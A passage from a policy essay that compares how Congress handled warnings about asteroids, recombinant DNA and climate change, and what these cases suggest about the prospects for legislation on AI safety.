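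The next goal came from Congress. In October 2002 NASA's science chief told the subcommittee that it would be premature to search comprehensively for smaller asteroids. ProSpace, a space lobbying group, had hosted a discussion of the threat in a Senate building that July, according to Spaceflight Now's *Panel* (2002), and advocates published an open letter to Congress a year later. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, introduced a bill in 2004 that died. He introduced it again in 2005, and the committee approved it by voice vote. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) puts the cost at $20 million a year for two years and notes that the bill imposed no requirements on private companies. Congress included the bill in that December's NASA authorisation law, with a target of finding 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres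 wide within 15 years.

NASA missed the deadline, and at a House hearing on 15 May 2025 the subcommittee's chairman said the agency had found about 44 per cent of the asteroids, according to Inside Outer Space. The space telescope meant to find most of the others should launch in September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, and was still being assembled in October (NASA, 2026). A few scientists got their warning into law with very little organised help, but the law gave NASA a target without enough money to meet it.

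### Recombinant DNA: scientists for and against a law

In the early 1970s geneticists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that this could create new diseases or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The first warnings came from inside the field. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to object to an experiment Berg was planning with a virus that causes tumours in hamsters (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In 1974 researchers voluntarily stopped the kinds of experiment that worried them most. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on conditions for resuming them.

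Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. Later that year he introduced a bill with two Republicans. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for the scientists it paid, but they didn't cover company laboratories.

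Some communities weren't satisfied with the NIH guidelines either. The council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got Harvard and MIT to suspend their riskier experiments in 1976, then allowed them under slightly stricter rules. Other towns began writing their own. By spring 1977 many researchers were asking Congress for a national law, mainly to avoid a different set of rules in every town. AI companies made nearly the same argument against state laws in 2025.

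The researchers changed their minds when they saw Kennedy's new bill. It would have let an 11-member commission, with six seats held by non-biologists, set standards and license laboratories. That June, 137 participants at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. By August, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, a group led by Harlyn Halvorson, a past president of the American Society for Microbiology, had united more than two dozen scientific organisations in what he called "an amazing coalition". One university lobbyist told Fields, "We hope they won't take the bill up so it can fester awhile."

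Universities also tried to shape the legislation in the House. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard lobbied for a clause letting federal rules override local ones and withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the clause. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

In 1977 most observers expected Congress to pass a law regulating recombinant DNA research. Members introduced about sixteen bills over several years, but none became law. Scientists' lobbying was one reason. The NIH guidelines also gave members a working alternative, and almost everyone in the debate agreed that any law would use the same safety standards. They disagreed mainly about who would run the system and whether towns could set stricter rules. The evidence was also becoming more reassuring. Halvorson argued that four years of experiments had shown that adding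 foreign DNA to bacteria either reduced their ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. We can't tell how much each of these factors would have mattered without the others.

Congress sometimes legislates on biology even when scientists have voluntarily restrained their own work. In December 2015 President Obama signed a spending law with a provision blocking the use of gene editing to make heritable changes in people, according to *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017). As with asteroids, members attached the provision to a larger bill that was going to pass anyway.

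### What three cases can support

The table sets these warnings beside AI safety.

| Danger | Who warned | Who organised for action | Who opposed | Attention in Congress | Law or programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Climate scientists | Environmental groups | Fossil-fuel and other companies, later most Republicans | 168 hearings, 1969–2006 | Research law in 1990; subsidies in 2022, partly repealed; no overall limit on emissions |
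| Asteroids | A few astronomers | An engineers' society and small space groups | Mainly NASA, over cost | Hearings in 1993, 1998 and 2002, then occasionally | Search programme; detection target in law since 2005 |
| Recombinant DNA | Geneticists | Some towns, senators and critical scientists | Geneticists and universities | Many hearings and about 16 bills | NIH guidelines; no law |
| AI safety | AI researchers and company heads | Safety groups | Much of the industry and the White House | Hearings, letters and bills since 2023 | Voluntary promises; no law by early December 2026 |

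In all three earlier cases, scientists got Congress's attention without a mass movement coming first. This counts against the strong claim that warnings go nowhere until a large organisation takes them up. But Hansen had help from Wirth, and the astronomers had help from Dawson, Brown and the engineers' lobbying. The cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that a warning needs someone in or near Congress who is willing to work on it, and that person doesn't have to come from an advocacy group.

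The number of hearings was a poor guide to legislation. Congress held 168 hearings on climate change without limiting emissions, but set a legal target for the asteroid search after a handful. Opposition fits the outcomes better, since only the asteroid warning, which threatened no company or profession, produced the law its supporters asked for within 20 years. Cost may matter more than opponents' skill. People organise against measures they will have to pay for, so the three cases can't show whether Congress avoids organised opponents or expensive laws.

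Three cases can also fit an explanation by luck. If a factor has nothing to do with whether Congress legislates and has an even chance of matching the outcome of each case, it will match all three one time in eight. A researcher who considers eight such factors, such as the fame of the scientists or the party of the committee chair, has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one that matches all three. These three warnings are also famous, and nobody knows how many others reached a congressional office and went no further.

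The cases are more useful for judging particular AI proposals than for predicting what Congress will do about AI safety as a whole. A bill that funds a federal office to study advanced models resembles the asteroid search. Licensing and compulsory audits are more like the Kennedy bill and limits on emissions, because they impose costs on organisations that can afford lobbyists.

### Why AI may turn out differently

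Fossil-fuel companies mostly disputed that there was a problem, and Congress spent years hearing arguments about whether the planet was warming. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, warn about their own products, which has made that kind of dispute harder to sustain, although some industry leaders still play the danger down.

The geneticists also warned about their own work and then lobbied against a bill to control it, so they are the closest precedent for companies that do both. Unlike AI companies, they weren't yet selling a product, and they depended on public money. The NIH could stop funding a scientist who broke its guidelines, so self-regulation had some force even without a law. No federal agency has similar power over companies that raise their money from investors, so the promises those companies made at the White House in September are a weaker substitute for legislation than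 the NIH guidelines were.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of the older warnings. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's path decades ahead, so Congress could reasonably set a 15-year target. Carbon dioxide rises by a similar amount each year. The Mythos announcement and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in came only about three months apart.

That speed could help advocates, since new incidents may keep reviving attention. It also makes a safe record less reassuring. Geneticists could learn something about the next experiment from four years of safe ones because the basic technique had stayed the same, but four safe years with AI would mostly be evidence about models that companies had already replaced. A law that identifies dangerous systems by a fixed training cost, as the kill-switch bill does, has the same difficulty, because developers may later be able to train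 an equally capable system for less.
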